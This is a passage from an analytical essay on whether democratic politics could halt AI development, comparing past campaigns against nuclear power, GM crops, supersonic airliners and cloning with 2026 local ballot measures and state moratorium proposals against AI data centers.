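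The governments handled the comments differently. Colombia published its final plan six days after the consultation closed and said that citizens had improved it, but the plan kept the structure and content of the draft. The American agency's report mentioned the consultation without explaining how the comments had affected the report. Australia did better, holding a town hall and roundtables, publishing a response that linked public concerns to planned measures, and setting up a temporary expert group to advise on safeguards.

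Aaronson and Moreno then placed each government on a standard scale of public participation, to which they had added their own categories. They concluded that all three had informed, consulted and acknowledged the public, but none had been "responsive", because none had really changed its policy as a result. That conclusion seems a little harsh on Australia, whose officials did link the expert group to what people had told them.

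The study is only weak evidence against Premise 4. People who answer a government notice are volunteers with strong views or professional interests, so a government that ignores them has not necessarily ignored the majority. The consultations were also about how to govern AI, and a halt was not among the options. The study does establish that these governments had a channel for public opinion on AI and made little use of it.

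### How far the general findings apply to AI

AI differs most from the issues in these studies in how fast it changes. Gilens and Page checked whether the government acted on each proposal within four years, which is a reasonable period for a tax or a welfare program. If the record for computing capacity at a single AI site keeps doubling every seven months, it will grow more than a hundredfold in that time. By the time a legislature responded to public opinion at its normal speed, AI might no longer exist in the form people had objected to.

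The record of public opinion on AI is also short. Wlezien could compare nearly two decades of surveys with annual budgets. AI has no equivalent of a budget line, so researchers would have to decide how restrictive a testing law or a data center permit is before they could measure whether policy was following opinion.

AI meets only some of the conditions that make governments more responsive to public opinion. Majorities in both parties think AI is moving too fast, and lopsided majorities tend to get more of what they want. But the issue has low salience, and companies have more influence over policy when the public is paying little attention, especially on technical questions. An accident or a wave of layoffs could raise salience quickly, and the older studies suggest that policy would then follow opinion more closely.

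Judging by the general record, a popular restriction such as mandatory safety testing has roughly even odds of adoption within four years. This estimate is rough because the 47% rate averages very different policies, most of which had no rich new industry spending money on both sides. The odds for a halt must be considerably lower. It has no settled majority behind it and would have to pass the same veto points, and each popular restriction that passed first would leave fewer people demanding a halt.

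## Technologies that democracies stopped, and some they did not

Policy matches majority opinion only about half the time, and halting AI would be a much bigger step than most of the policies that figure covers. Past fights over unpopular technologies are a closer comparison. The table lists five that ended in a stop or near-stop, then three in which the technology continued. GM (genetically modified) crops are plants whose DNA scientists have altered. Reproductive cloning means creating a baby who is a genetic copy of another person.

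| Technology | Public opinion | Who decided | Outcome | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, Austria | Evenly split | Voters, 1978 | A finished plant never opened | Still in force |
| Nuclear power, Germany | Roughly even before 1986, strongly against in 2011 | Parliament, 2002 and 2011 | The last reactors closed in 2023 | Still in force |
| GM crops, European Union | About 6 in 10 against | National governments | New approvals stopped, and farmers grow very little | Approvals resumed in 2004, but many national bans remain |
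| Supersonic airliner, United States | Organized opposition | Congress, 1971 | Funding ended | No American model has entered service |
| Human reproductive cloning | About 9 in 10 Americans against | Mostly national legislatures | Dozens of countries banned it | Still in force |
| Nuclear power, France | Roughly even in 1978 | The government | The program went ahead | Still in use |
| GM crops, United States | Over 9 in 10 for labels | Federal agencies | Farmers adopted them | Since 1996 |
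| Nuclear weapons, United States | About 7 in 10 for a freeze | The president and Congress | No freeze, but later treaties | Still in use |

The size of the majority doesn't explain these results. Austria gave up nuclear power after a vote of 50.47% to 49.53%, while a large majority of Americans wanted a nuclear weapons freeze and didn't get one.

### How the five stops came about

Austria had already built its first nuclear plant, at Zwentendorf, when voters rejected it in a referendum on November 5, 1978. Construction cost more than 14 billion schillings, or about a billion euros, according to Nonument's *Nuclear Power Plant Zwentendorf*. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, a Social Democrat, wanted to open the plant and called the referendum after failing to win over opposition members of parliament. *Protests and Referendum Against the Zwentendorf Nuclear Power Plant*, by the House of Austrian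 History, puts turnout at 64% and the margin at about 30,000 votes. The plant would probably have opened if 15,000 people had voted the other way. Parliament banned nuclear power that December.

The vote was partly about Kreisky. He hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave supporters of the conservative opposition a reason to vote No. Kolb, in *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, calls the result a "sort of an accident" and thinks the anti-nuclear side would have lost if most conservative leaders had not argued for a No. PLAGE, an Austrian anti-nuclear group, disputes that Kreisky's threat decided the result, citing a 1980 survey of 1,500 Austrians in which 52.5% would still have voted No. The survey is good evidence that the public did not regret its decision, but weaker evidence of why people made it, because the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania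 happened between the vote and the survey.

Kreisky and his successors kept looking for a way to open the plant and, according to hdgö, gave up only after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. However, *after the referendum*, Zwentendorf's own account, reports that the owners had already agreed on a "secret liquidation" of their company in 1985. The narrow vote therefore kept the plant from opening until other events made the decision permanent.

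Germany took much longer. Protesters occupied the site of a planned plant at Wyhl in 1975, and the Green Party grew partly out of the movement. In 2002, a government of Social Democrats and Greens passed a law to phase out nuclear power. Angela Merkel's government extended the life of the reactors in 2010, a change worth around €73 billion in extra profits to the energy companies. The Fukushima disaster in Japan happened a few months later. Merkel, facing state elections in which the Greens were gaining, shut the oldest reactors. Parliament then voted 513 to 79 to close the rest, and the last three closed in April 2023.

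In the European Union, a company needs approval to sell or plant a GM crop, and a minority of national governments can block it. The EU approved no new GM crops between late 1998 and 2004. In June 1999 five governments, including those of France and Italy, said they would hold up approvals until there were stricter rules on labeling and tracing. The World Trade Organization later ruled that the delay had broken trade rules, but the ruling had little effect on what farmers grew. Since 2015 each country has been able to ban cultivation within its borders, and more than half have done so. Europe still imports large amounts of GM soy for animal feed, so Europeans rejected growing GM crops much more thoroughly than using them.

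The Boeing 2707, an American supersonic airliner, depended on public money. Critics objected to its sonic booms, pollution and cost, and more than 30 environmental, labor and consumer groups lobbied against it. In March 1971 the Senate voted 51 to 46 to end the funding, after the government had spent about $1 billion. The project also had serious technical problems and rising costs, so protest was probably only one cause of the decision. Britain and France continued with their own supersonic airliner, Concorde, which carried passengers from 1976 to 2003.

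Of the technologies in this section, human reproductive cloning has come closest to being stopped worldwide. After scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, many countries outlawed cloning people. In 2001, 88% of Americans told Gallup that cloning humans was morally wrong. The House of Representatives twice approved a ban, but Congress never passed one. Senators agreed that nobody should clone a baby but disagreed about whether scientists should be able to clone embryos for research. Even so, there is no credible report of a cloned baby anywhere. The procedure is dangerous, hardly anyone wants it, and a doctor who tried it would risk their career.

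### Three technologies that continued

France had a large anti-nuclear movement, but opponents of nuclear power were not a large majority of the public. The government adopted a huge building program in 1974 without a vote in parliament. In July 1977, a protest by 40,000 to 60,000 people against a reactor at Malville ended in violence between demonstrators and police. After his election in 1981, President François Mitterrand, a Socialist, cancelled one disputed plant at Plogoff in Brittany but kept nearly all the rest of the program. By 1988 nuclear power supplied 70% of French electricity, compared with the 68% planned in 1974.

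American regulators treated GM crops much like other crops, and farmers began planting them on a large scale in 1996. GM varieties now account for more than 90% of the country's corn, soybeans and cotton. In a 2013 New York Times poll, 93% of Americans wanted labels on food with GM ingredients, though this doesn't mean they wanted a ban. Californians narrowly rejected mandatory labels in a 2012 referendum after an expensive industry campaign against them. Congress required disclosure in 2016, about 20 years after large-scale planting began. The law was acceptable to the food industry and overrode a stricter one in Vermont.

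The nuclear freeze campaign wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Ten states held referendums on a freeze in 1982, and voters in nine of them supported it. The House passed a resolution in favor in 1983, but it was nonbinding and the Senate rejected its own version. Ronald Reagan opposed the freeze and won 49 states in 1984, which suggests that many of its supporters voted on other issues.

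The campaign may still have had an effect. Reagan at first suggested that the Soviets had manipulated the protesters, but he later told the protesters, "I'm with you." In 1983 he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained a hot issue, he might propose to the Soviet leader that they eliminate all nuclear weapons. A treaty in 1987 eliminated a class of missiles, though Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power was probably a more important cause than the campaign.

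### Why similar protests had different results

Kitschelt (1986), in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest*, compared the anti-nuclear movements of the United States, West Germany, Sweden and France. The movements had similar aims and faced similar alliances of companies and officials. He attributed their different results to how open each political system was and how strong each state was. An open system gives outsiders many chances to influence policy while the government is making it, for instance through parties and hearings. A strong state can carry out the policies it chooses, while in a weak state courts, regions and agencies can obstruct them.

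The table adds two measures of outcomes to his classification. The delays are averages, as of 1984, for plants due for completion between 1976 and 1980. The last column gives Kolb's estimate of the share of intended reactors that did not go ahead, or that closed early, before the Chernobyl accident.

| Country | Access for outsiders | State capacity | Average delay (months) | Reactors prevented (%) |
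|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Open | Weak | 86 | 40 |
| West Germany | Closed | Weak | 56 | 34 |
| Sweden | Open | Strong | 26 | 7.6 |
| France | Closed | Strong | 16 | 0 |

In these four countries, the weakness of the state mattered more than its openness. Sweden even held a national referendum on nuclear power in 1980, and parliament then promised to phase it out by 2010, but the plants already under construction still opened.

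The courts were an important part of the difference. German law required every safety precaution that science and technology allowed, a standard vague enough that judges could assess a plant's safety themselves. In 1977 they suspended work on several plants, including one at Brokdorf. French law had no such standard, so opponents could challenge little except procedure. They sued over more than 14 planned plants between 1975 and 1981, and almost always lost.

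But even in the United States and West Germany, Kitschelt notes, no appeals court had permanently revoked a license when he wrote. Lawsuits instead delayed plants, which made them more expensive. Kolb cites an estimate that delays from court orders and changing safety rules raised the cost of German nuclear electricity from 6.1 to 14.7 pfennigs per kilowatt-hour, though the estimate appeared in a nuclear industry magazine, which had an interest in blaming the courts. After the 1973 oil crisis, demand for electricity also grew more slowly than companies had expected. A plant that was five years late might no longer be needed, so companies cancelled many plants.

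Other researchers think this account is too simple. Kriesi, in *The Political Opportunity Structure of New Social Movements*, objects that Kitschelt mixed formal institutions with the balance of power among parties at the time. Kriesi considers West Germany's formal institutions fairly open because they included a federal system and strong courts. Rucht (1990), in *Campaigns, skirmishes and battles*, concludes that the theory can't account for the variety of groups and tactics in the United States, France and West Germany.

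Kriesi draws a distinction that is important for AI, between movements that try to prevent something new and movements that try to get the state to do something new. Weak states make prevention easier because they have many veto points. But they rarely help movements that want the government to act, because such a state may agree to a demand and then be unable to carry it out.

Kolb tested Kitschelt's idea on 18 rich democracies. He scored how open each country's institutions were, based on features such as federalism, strong courts and referendums, and compared the scores with the share of reactors prevented. The two were almost unrelated across all 18 countries (a rank correlation of 0.11, where 1 would be a perfect match). The correlation rose to 0.51 when he left out Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway, which had never introduced nuclear power.

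His explanation is sunk costs. A government that has not built anything yet loses fairly little by giving up, so opponents don't need many points at which to block it. One that has already spent billions will persist, so opponents need courts or regional governments to obstruct it. This makes sense, but it doesn't explain why Austria gave up a finished plant when its institutions scored only 3 on a scale where Switzerland scored 10.

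Conflict among politicians correlated most closely with success, at 0.63 for all 18 countries and 0.59 for the smaller group. Public opinion had a weaker but still statistically significant correlation, at 0.57 and 0.43. The strength of the protest movement had no statistically significant correlation with success. Ireland's movement prevented everything despite being weaker than France's, which got the highest possible score for strength and prevented nothing. The finding about politicians is a little less informative than it looks, because a major party's turn against nuclear power is often already a step towards cancelling it.

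### Five other possible explanations

Every stopped technology in the table had a tolerable substitute. Airlines had ordinary jets, European farmers had ordinary seeds, and Austria had rivers, coal and imported electricity. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that damage the ozone layer, also had substitutes. DuPont, a leading producer, came to support an international agreement against CFCs in the 1980s when it realized it could profit from selling replacements. But American farmers also had ordinary seeds and chose GM ones, so a substitute makes a technology easier to stop without making that outcome likely. Countries that depended on imported energy did not reliably build nuclear plants either. Kolb found no connection between this dependence and the share of reactors built, and Denmark rejected nuclear power even though it imported more of its energy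 than most of Europe.

Visible sites give opponents somewhere to gather and often something to challenge in court. Protesters occupied the site at Wyhl, and activists in Europe tore up fields of GM crops. France had many sites and fierce local resistance, but its courts gave opponents few ways to challenge the projects. Cloning stopped even though it had no such sites. A site seems to help mainly when the project still needs a permit that someone is willing to refuse or delay.

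Who gains from a technology also matters. GM crops saved farmers money and made money for seed companies, but European shoppers saw no benefit in their food. A supersonic airliner would have served a few rich passengers while everyone under its route heard the boom. Large profits alone don't protect a technology. Merkel reversed the German energy companies' extension even though it was worth €73 billion. Companies are in a stronger position when many ordinary people would also miss the product.

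Military value appears to make a technology much harder to stop, as in the failure of the nuclear freeze. Yet some countries have given up nuclear weapons or plans to build them. Sweden ended its weapons program in 1968 because a small arsenal would have offered little protection at a high cost, and because the program divided the governing party. Kazakhstan accepted American money and technical help to give up the weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union. A protest movement had already helped close the Soviet test site there. Both governments could conclude that they were safer without the weapons, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union each feared that the other would keep building them.

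The evidence on accidents is better, because Chernobyl affected many countries at the same time. Koopmans and Duyvendak, in *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, counted newspaper reports of anti-nuclear protests in Germany, France, Switzerland and the Netherlands before and after the disaster. Protests increased enormously in Germany, slightly in France and Switzerland, and not at all in the Netherlands. Differences in radiation between the countries were too small to explain this. Radiation reached up to 400 times the normal level in parts of France, while the authorities assured people that they were safe.

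The German movement was already mobilized. Less than a month before Chernobyl, 80,000 people had demonstrated against a nuclear reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf, which the Social Democrats also opposed. In the Netherlands, an election was approaching and the government quickly postponed its decision on new reactors, which left people with little to protest against. Accidents therefore seem to have the largest effect when a movement already exists and a decision is pending. An accident isn't essential, though, since Austria voted before either Three Mile Island or Chernobyl, and GM crops have never had a comparable disaster.

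Eight cases are too few to separate the effects of five factors, especially when several occur together, but they can disprove simple rules, such as that a technology continues whenever it is profitable or stops whenever there is a disaster.

### When bans and opinions reverse

Governments have reversed or begun to reconsider many of their decisions against nuclear power, particularly since Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 raised energy prices and made them worry about supply. Belgium repealed its phase-out law in 2025. Sweden dropped its phase-out years ago and now wants new reactors. The Italian government has proposed a return to nuclear power, although Italians voted against it in 1987 and 2011. In the United States, the share of adults who favor more nuclear plants rose from 43% in 2020 to 59% in 2025, according to the Pew Research Center. AI has contributed to the revival, because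 companies need electricity for their data centers. Microsoft has agreed to buy the output of a reactor at Three Mile Island once it restarts.

Germany's ban on nuclear power outlasted public support for it. When the last reactors closed in April 2023, 59% of Germans polled by Infratest dimap said ending nuclear power was wrong, and 34% said it was right. Status quo bias, which had favored the energy companies for decades, now favored their opponents, and the reactors closed anyway because the law was already in place and reopening the question would have split the government.

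In 1990 Swiss voters approved a ten-year moratorium on building new nuclear plants. It expired, and in 2003 they refused to renew it. In 2017, after the Fukushima accident, they approved a law that forbids new plants, but in 2025 the government proposed lifting that ban.

Other restrictions have loosened. EU negotiators agreed in December 2025 to ease the rules for many gene-edited plants. Gene editing changes a plant's DNA without necessarily adding genes from another species. In June 2025, President Trump ordered regulators to repeal a 1973 ban on civilian supersonic flights over land.

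Some of these reversals fit the thermostatic model, in which people want less of a policy once they have it. But protest doesn't always decline after a movement wins. In the United States, anti-nuclear protest tended to increase after companies cancelled reactors and decrease after they finished them.

In vitro fertilization (IVF), in which doctors fertilize an egg outside the body, shows how much opinion can change once people see the results. Before the first birth, many people found the idea unnatural and feared that the children would be deformed. Britain's Medical Research Council refused to fund the scientists who developed it. Louise Brown was born in England in July 1978, apparently healthy, and in a Gallup poll that August, 60% of Americans favored the procedure. In 2024, 82% considered it morally acceptable. The US government declined to fund IVF research for more than a decade,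 but private clinics carried on without its money.

IVF became popular because it gave millions of people children and the worst fears about it proved wrong. AI products might become popular in the same way. IVF is a poor guide to superintelligence, though, because one healthy baby was good evidence that the next would be healthy, while a safe AI system is weaker evidence that a much more capable successor will be safe.

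People may also get used to a technology because they can't stop it. Koopmans and Duyvendak compared opinion on nuclear power in eight countries in 1978 and 1987. In France, opponents slightly outnumbered supporters in 1978, but supporters led by 3 points in 1987. Over the same period, Denmark went from a 3-point lead for supporters to a 49-point lead for opponents, and Italy went from a 24-point lead for supporters to a 46-point lead for opponents. The countries that ended up with the most nuclear power were not the ones where the public had favored it most at the start. Koopmans and Duyvendak conclude that opinion followed the success or failure of the anti-nuclear movement, because people stop regarding something as a problem once it looks unavoidable.

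The comparison covers only two dates, one before Chernobyl and one after. Italy closed its nuclear plants after the disaster and a referendum, so opinion there probably changed before policy did. The argument that opinion follows policy is more convincing for France. If it is right, AI companies could benefit from continuing despite opposition, since some opponents would give up and come to accept the technology.

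### Whether protest made the difference

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, argues in *The Coming Wave* (2023) that general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the printing press, nearly always spread eventually. Charlie Harrison, who has taken part in AI protests, responded with a review of protests against technologies. He objects that this spread can take a long time, and gives the example of Japan, whose rulers shut out much foreign technology for more than two centuries. He also thinks AI is better compared with technologies that had similar backers, such as large companies and competing states, than with electricity, which began with individual inventors.

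Harrison estimated how many percentage points protest added to the chance of each result. He gave 30 to 50 points for the European stop on GM approvals, 10 to 30 for Germany's nuclear phase-out, and 5 to 15 for the arms treaties that followed the freeze campaign. One of his highest estimates, 30 to 60 points, was for the cancellation of a Harvard experiment on cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. Researchers had planned a test flight in Sweden that would release no particles, but they put it on hold in 2021 after environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people, objected. Harrison spent two to four hours on most cases and says he is uncertain about them.

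Harrison originally measured the effect of protest as 100% minus the chance that the result would have happened without it. Readers pointed out that this wrongly treats a result as having been certain because it happened. Suppose a ban had a 40% chance without protest and a 60% chance with it, and the ban then passed. The original measure would put the effect of protest at 60 percentage points, although protest had added only 20. Harrison changed the definition to the chance with protest minus the chance without it, which is correct in principle. But nobody can observe either chance, so the figures are still educated guesses.

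Another reader argued that none of the industries in the review could spend as much on lobbying as AI companies can, or seemed as important to national competitiveness. Harrison replied that the profits at stake in German nuclear power were also enormous and that nuclear weapons were clearly strategic. He accepted that AI may be more strategically important than any of his cases.

A larger problem is that he mostly collected successes. Suppose that 100 technologies met strong opposition, that democracies stopped 10 of them, and that a dramatic accident came before 8 of the 10 stops. Someone who studied only those 10 might conclude that accidents are crucial to stopping a technology. But if accidents also struck 72 of the 90 technologies that weren't stopped, the rate would be 80% in both groups, and accidents wouldn't explain why some were stopped and others weren't. We also can't learn how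 often protest works from a list of successes, because that requires counting the failures.

Kolb makes the same complaint about research on protest movements in general, which has concentrated on strong or successful ones. His own study does better, since it includes five countries where the movement prevented no reactors, but it covers only one technology.

The bias can also run in the other direction. A technology that people stop early may later look as if it was never going to work, so historians don't count it as a success for protest. Failed campaigns can last for decades and are easier to remember. Nobody has a complete list of technologies that democracies might have stopped, so there is no reliable success rate to apply to AI.

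### How AI compares

The table scores frontier AI on the five factors, along with two from the research on nuclear power. The scores are rough judgments.

| Factor | Frontier AI | Effect on the chance of a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | Existing models would remain, but nothing replaces better ones | Mixed |
| Visible sites | Data centers are large and unpopular | Raises it |
| Who gains | Companies, investors and many ordinary users | Lowers it |
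| Military value | High | Lowers it |
| Dramatic accident | Nothing with the political impact of Chernobyl | Lowers it for now |
| Points for blocking | Mostly protect development, which needs no general license | Lowers it |
| Conflict among politicians | Growing, but few leaders want a halt | Mixed |

On balance, frontier AI looks more like the technologies that continued. European GM crops are the most encouraging precedent for people who want a halt, because campaigners beat rich companies even though no disaster had occurred. But the crops offered shoppers very little, had no military value, and needed official approval. About half of American adults already use chatbots, and governments see AI as important to their security, partly because of rivalry with China.

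Superintelligence resembles reproductive cloning more closely. Nobody has built it, so a ban would not take away a product that people depend on. Kolb's finding about countries that had yet to build a reactor also suggests that a technology is easier to stop before it arrives. However, almost no one was investing in cloned babies, while AI companies are spending huge sums on work that leads toward superintelligence. Much of that work also improves products people want now, so a legislature would have trouble separating superintelligence from ordinary progress in AI, whereas it could ban reproductive cloning without affecting the rest of medicine.

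The comparison with nuclear power fails when opponents of AI fear a harm that a national ban may not prevent. Austrians who voted to keep the Zwentendorf plant closed got what they voted for, because no nuclear plant operated in Austria, whatever other countries did. Opponents of an AI data center can win in the same way. People who fear that superintelligence could cause human extinction gain much less from a national ban if another country builds it. Most of the victories in these cases were local or national, but the main argument for halting AI is the fear of a global harm.

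Reactors also stayed roughly the same while people argued about them, so a five-year delay could ruin a plant's economics. Delaying one data center by five years would hurt its owner, but frontier AI would keep advancing elsewhere, and the next data center could use newer chips. The slow obstruction that worked against reactors in the United States and West Germany would have to delay most of the AI industry at once to have a similar effect.

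## Local votes against data centers

Opponents of reactors and GM crops did best where each project needed approval. AI data centers need the same kind of approval, and on November 3, 2026, voters in ten states could refuse it. EconoTimes' *U.S. Voters Weigh 41 Local Measures That Could Limit Data Center Growth* (2026) counted 41 local measures in 38 places. Voters took the restrictive side in all but one. Mahoney's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) lists the states as California, Florida, Illinois, Kansas, Maine, Nevada, New Jersey, North Dakota, Ohio and Wisconsin, and reports that 77% of voters rejected data center development.

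### What the measures did

The 41 measures ranged from permanent bans to questions with no legal force. The table uses a count by Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of elections, as reported by Williams (2026) in *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures*.

| Result | Measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban passed | 5 | Alhambra, California |
| Partial ban passed | 12 | Sunbury, Ohio |
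| Six-month moratorium passed | 3 | Three communities in Maine |
| Other restriction or statement of opposition passed | 7 | Perry, Ohio |
| Measure to help developers failed | 13 | Wilmington, Ohio |
| Restriction failed | 1 | Harwood, North Dakota |

Of the 40 restrictive outcomes, 27 required a majority to vote yes, so these results can't be explained by the fact that voters sometimes reject any ballot measure they are unsure about. In Harwood, the one exception, voters turned down an extra review of industrial projects in general rather than approving a data center.

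The full bans passed easily. Alhambra's got about 82% of the vote. In Edgewater, Florida, about 77% voted to amend the city charter to ban building, expanding or operating a new data center there.

Most of the partial bans in Ohio set a size limit, usually 25 megawatts. The largest AI data center in November 2026 could draw about 40 times as much. The limit rules out any site useful for training a frontier model but allows a building that runs a hospital's computers, so a partial ban affects an AI company almost as much as a full one. The difference between partial and full bans may explain why the counts differ. Williams counts three full bans in Ohio, while Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, lists five: Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua.

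Other measures require voter approval for certain projects. In Grove City, Ohio, voters must now approve any project that covers more than 50 acres, needs at least 20 megawatts or uses 500,000 gallons of water a day. Janesville, Wisconsin, voted on a rule for a former General Motors site. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* (2026) describes the rule as requiring voter approval before the city can sell, lease or develop the site for a project costing over $450 million.

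In advisory votes in Illinois, voters in Joliet and in the townships of Chouteau, Granite City and Nameoki said officials should not permit new data centers. The votes aren't binding, so officials can still permit them, though they would be taking a risk at the next election.

Ohio had 21 of the measures, in 18 communities, and voters sided against data centers on all of them. Piqua is a city of 20,000 where Meta plans a $1 billion data center of up to 1.4 gigawatts. Its residents voted two to one to ban data centers and removed the mayor, the vice mayor and a third city commissioner for approving Meta's project, according to The Highland County Press' *Data centers go 0-for-21 in ballot initiatives around Ohio*. In Wilmington, about 80% of voters rejected each of four proposals to rezone land for a data center.

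Some of the Ohio votes came after construction had begun. Trenton's ban passed with 80% of the vote, and its organizers hope it will keep out an 18-building Amazon campus. But Rogelberg (2026), in *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*, reports that the ban probably won't affect a four-building Amazon campus already under construction nearby. Ashville's voters chose to block a campus that builders had already started. American law often protects a project that has its permits and has begun construction, so Ashville and Piqua may both end up in court.

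### Why a town can stop what Congress can't

A data center developer needs land with the right zoning, building permits, power, water, and often a tax break, and local officials control several of these. AI companies need no license to train a model, so inaction in Congress helps them. Inaction helped their opponents in Wilmington, where the land was zoned for houses and stayed that way after voters rejected a change.

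Residents also put up with most of a data center's drawbacks and get few of its benefits. People who live nearby hear the cooling fans, but a chatbot works just as well for them if the computers are 500 miles away. So a town can refuse a data center and still use AI, although it gives up tax revenue and payments from the company, as the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, points out.

Local ballot measures can pass with few votes, and few institutions can block them. In April 2026, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, passed a measure to restrict data centers by requiring voter approval for certain large tax subsidies. It passed with 2,710 votes, and Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026) calls it the first of its kind. Citizens rather than officials started more than half of the data center measures on the November ballot.

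A ban passed by voters can also be hard to undo. When Monterey Park, California, voted for one in June, a campaigner told Governing that future city councils could not overturn it, even if developers paid for the campaigns of friendlier candidates. The investment firm behind the proposed site had already withdrawn in March. Counts of ballot results may therefore miss projects that developers drop.

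Local votes have limited power. Piqua can stop Meta from building there but not in the next county, and a state legislature that wanted data centers badly enough could usually override local bans.

### AI or a building

More people oppose nearby data centers than oppose most other things about AI. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 76% of voters in NBC News' exit poll said they would oppose a new data center in their community. Gallup had found about 70% opposed in May. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of respondents in Ohio favored a temporary ban on building new data centers.

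The towns that voted are not a random sample, since a measure is more likely to reach the ballot where opponents have already organized. But the 77% who voted against data centers is almost the same as the 76% in the exit poll, which covered voters in general. The towns may hold fairly typical views and differ from others mainly in having had a project to vote on.

Opponents cite practical worries about power bills, water, farmland, noise from generators and cooling systems, and strain on the local grid. Clayton Tucker, who won election as Texas agriculture commissioner after promising to fight data centers, said ranchers everywhere feared for their water. Near Upper Sandusky, a company had proposed a 150-megawatt gas plant on 46 acres that would sell its power to a data center next door. The company told residents it would not own or run the data center, so they could not know who would.

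Distrust of technology companies also contributes to the opposition. Perry's measure, which passed with more than 87%, requires data centers that accept tax breaks to put up a financial guarantee in case the promised tax revenue never arrives. Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, told Mansoor (2026), in *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway*, that people's concerns range from energy bills to health and include anger at how much power the technology industry's owners have. She said the election had given voters a tangible way to fight back by blocking data centers.

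These were mostly votes against the buildings rather than against AI. The measures limit data centers' use of power, land and water, and none of those described above limits what anyone may do with an AI model. A ban on large data centers would also stop one that streams films. Perry's residents asked for a guarantee and noise limits, which would make little sense if they thought nobody should build AI. In the TrueDot survey, more people worried about electricity bills than about harms from AI.

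Dislike of AI may still make people less willing to put up with the noise. Warehouses can also bring traffic and take up farmland, but they have not caused similar opposition. A survey experiment could test this by describing the same building to everyone and telling a random half that it will train AI. If opposition were much higher in that half, the votes would be partly about AI.

What companies need to do depends on why people object to data centers. On November 5, two days after the election, OpenAI published new commitments to the communities where it builds and asked lawmakers for clear rules on how the industry builds. Such promises could win over some people who object to the construction, but not people who object to superintelligence.

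### What the states are doing

States control far more land than towns do, and many were considering restrictions before the election. By June 2026, lawmakers in at least 14 states had introduced bills to ban data centers temporarily, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count reported by Ground News (2026). However, Ohio's legislature could not pass even a moderate bill, which would have created a separate electricity rate for data centers, capped local tax breaks at 50% and regulated their water use. WYSU's *Tax break debate stalls new Ohio data center laws. What now?* (2026) reports that the bill died in June after House members objected to extending a sales tax break.

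A group called Conserve Ohio wants to bypass the legislature by amending the state constitution to ban data centers with a peak load above 25 megawatts, which would rule out most modern ones, according to Henry, in *Ohio proposed constitutional amendment to ban data centers*. The group missed the 2026 ballot and is aiming for 2027. Qualifying has become harder because Ohio bases the number of signatures an amendment needs on turnout in the last election for governor, and Kasler (2026), in *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers*, reports that turnout in November was a record.

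The Democratic governors-elect of Texas, Ohio and Georgia all promised moratoriums on new data centers. They take office in January 2027, so they have not yet had the power to impose one.

Texas matters most, because about a quarter of the AI infrastructure planned in the United States is to be built there, according to *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026). Gina Hinojosa, who is running against Republican Governor Greg Abbott, promised an "immediate moratorium" until the legislature passes protections for Texans covering water, electricity, air and property rights. She also wants data center companies to hire union labor and stop using nondisclosure agreements. Abbott had already told the state's environmental regulator on September 21 to halt data center permits. Both parties in Texas have thus tried to claim a pause on permits as their own policy.

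In Georgia, Keisha Lance Bottoms has promised a "pause" on new construction when she takes office, according to Focal News' *Ohio Voters Reject Data Center Expansion at the Ballot Box* (2026). Ohio, where Amy Acton is governor-elect, already has 125 local moratoriums.

A governor can slow permits through state agencies but usually needs the legislature for anything lasting. ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026), an Associated Press story, lists five states where Democrats won full control of the government. Texas, Ohio and Georgia are not among them, so their governors will probably have to bargain with Republicans. Hinojosa would have some leverage because her planned moratorium would last until the legislature acts, giving lawmakers who want construction to resume a reason to pass the protections she is asking for. She would lose that leverage if a court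 ruled that she had no authority to impose the moratorium.

Of the 34 winning candidates for governor whose positions Data Center Watch tracked, 32 backed stronger rules and 12 backed bans or moratoriums. David Crowley, the governor-elect of Wisconsin, had opposed a moratorium until his Republican opponent attacked him for that position. After the election he was discussing milder measures, such as requiring developers to disclose their water and energy use and show that the community supports a project. If others do the same, several of the 12 will set conditions for building data centers instead of banning or pausing construction.

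### The proposed national moratorium

Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want a nationwide moratorium on data center construction until the country has strong rules for AI. Unlike a local ban, it could not be avoided by moving to another state. It is also aimed at AI itself, so construction would resume when Congress regulated AI, even if a developer had already found a cleaner source of water.

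The proposal has little chance of becoming law soon. Democrats won control of Congress in November, but President Trump, perhaps the industry's biggest champion, can veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers. Unless he changes his mind, the earliest realistic date is January 2029, when his term ends. The governors' positions also suggest that many politicians who want tougher rules would not vote for a general ban on building.

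Even if the moratorium passed, existing data centers would keep running. Companies could fit them with newer chips or build abroad, so the moratorium would probably slow the growth of American computing capacity a great deal without stopping the development of better models.

### How much delay local bans could cause

Training and running frontier AI takes computing capacity, so one can estimate how far a loss of data centers would set it back. Suppose that capacity doubles every nine months, a little more slowly than the record for a single site has been doubling. Suppose also that restrictions permanently remove a share f of it. That leaves 1 − f of what there would have been. Capacity keeps doubling from this lower level, so it catches up with where it would have been after

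delay = 9 × log₂(1/(1 − f)) months

If half the capacity is lost, one extra doubling makes up for it, which takes nine months.

| Share of capacity lost | Delay (months) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 |
| 25% | 3.7 |
| 45% | 7.8 |
| 50% | 9.0 |
| 90% | 29.9 |

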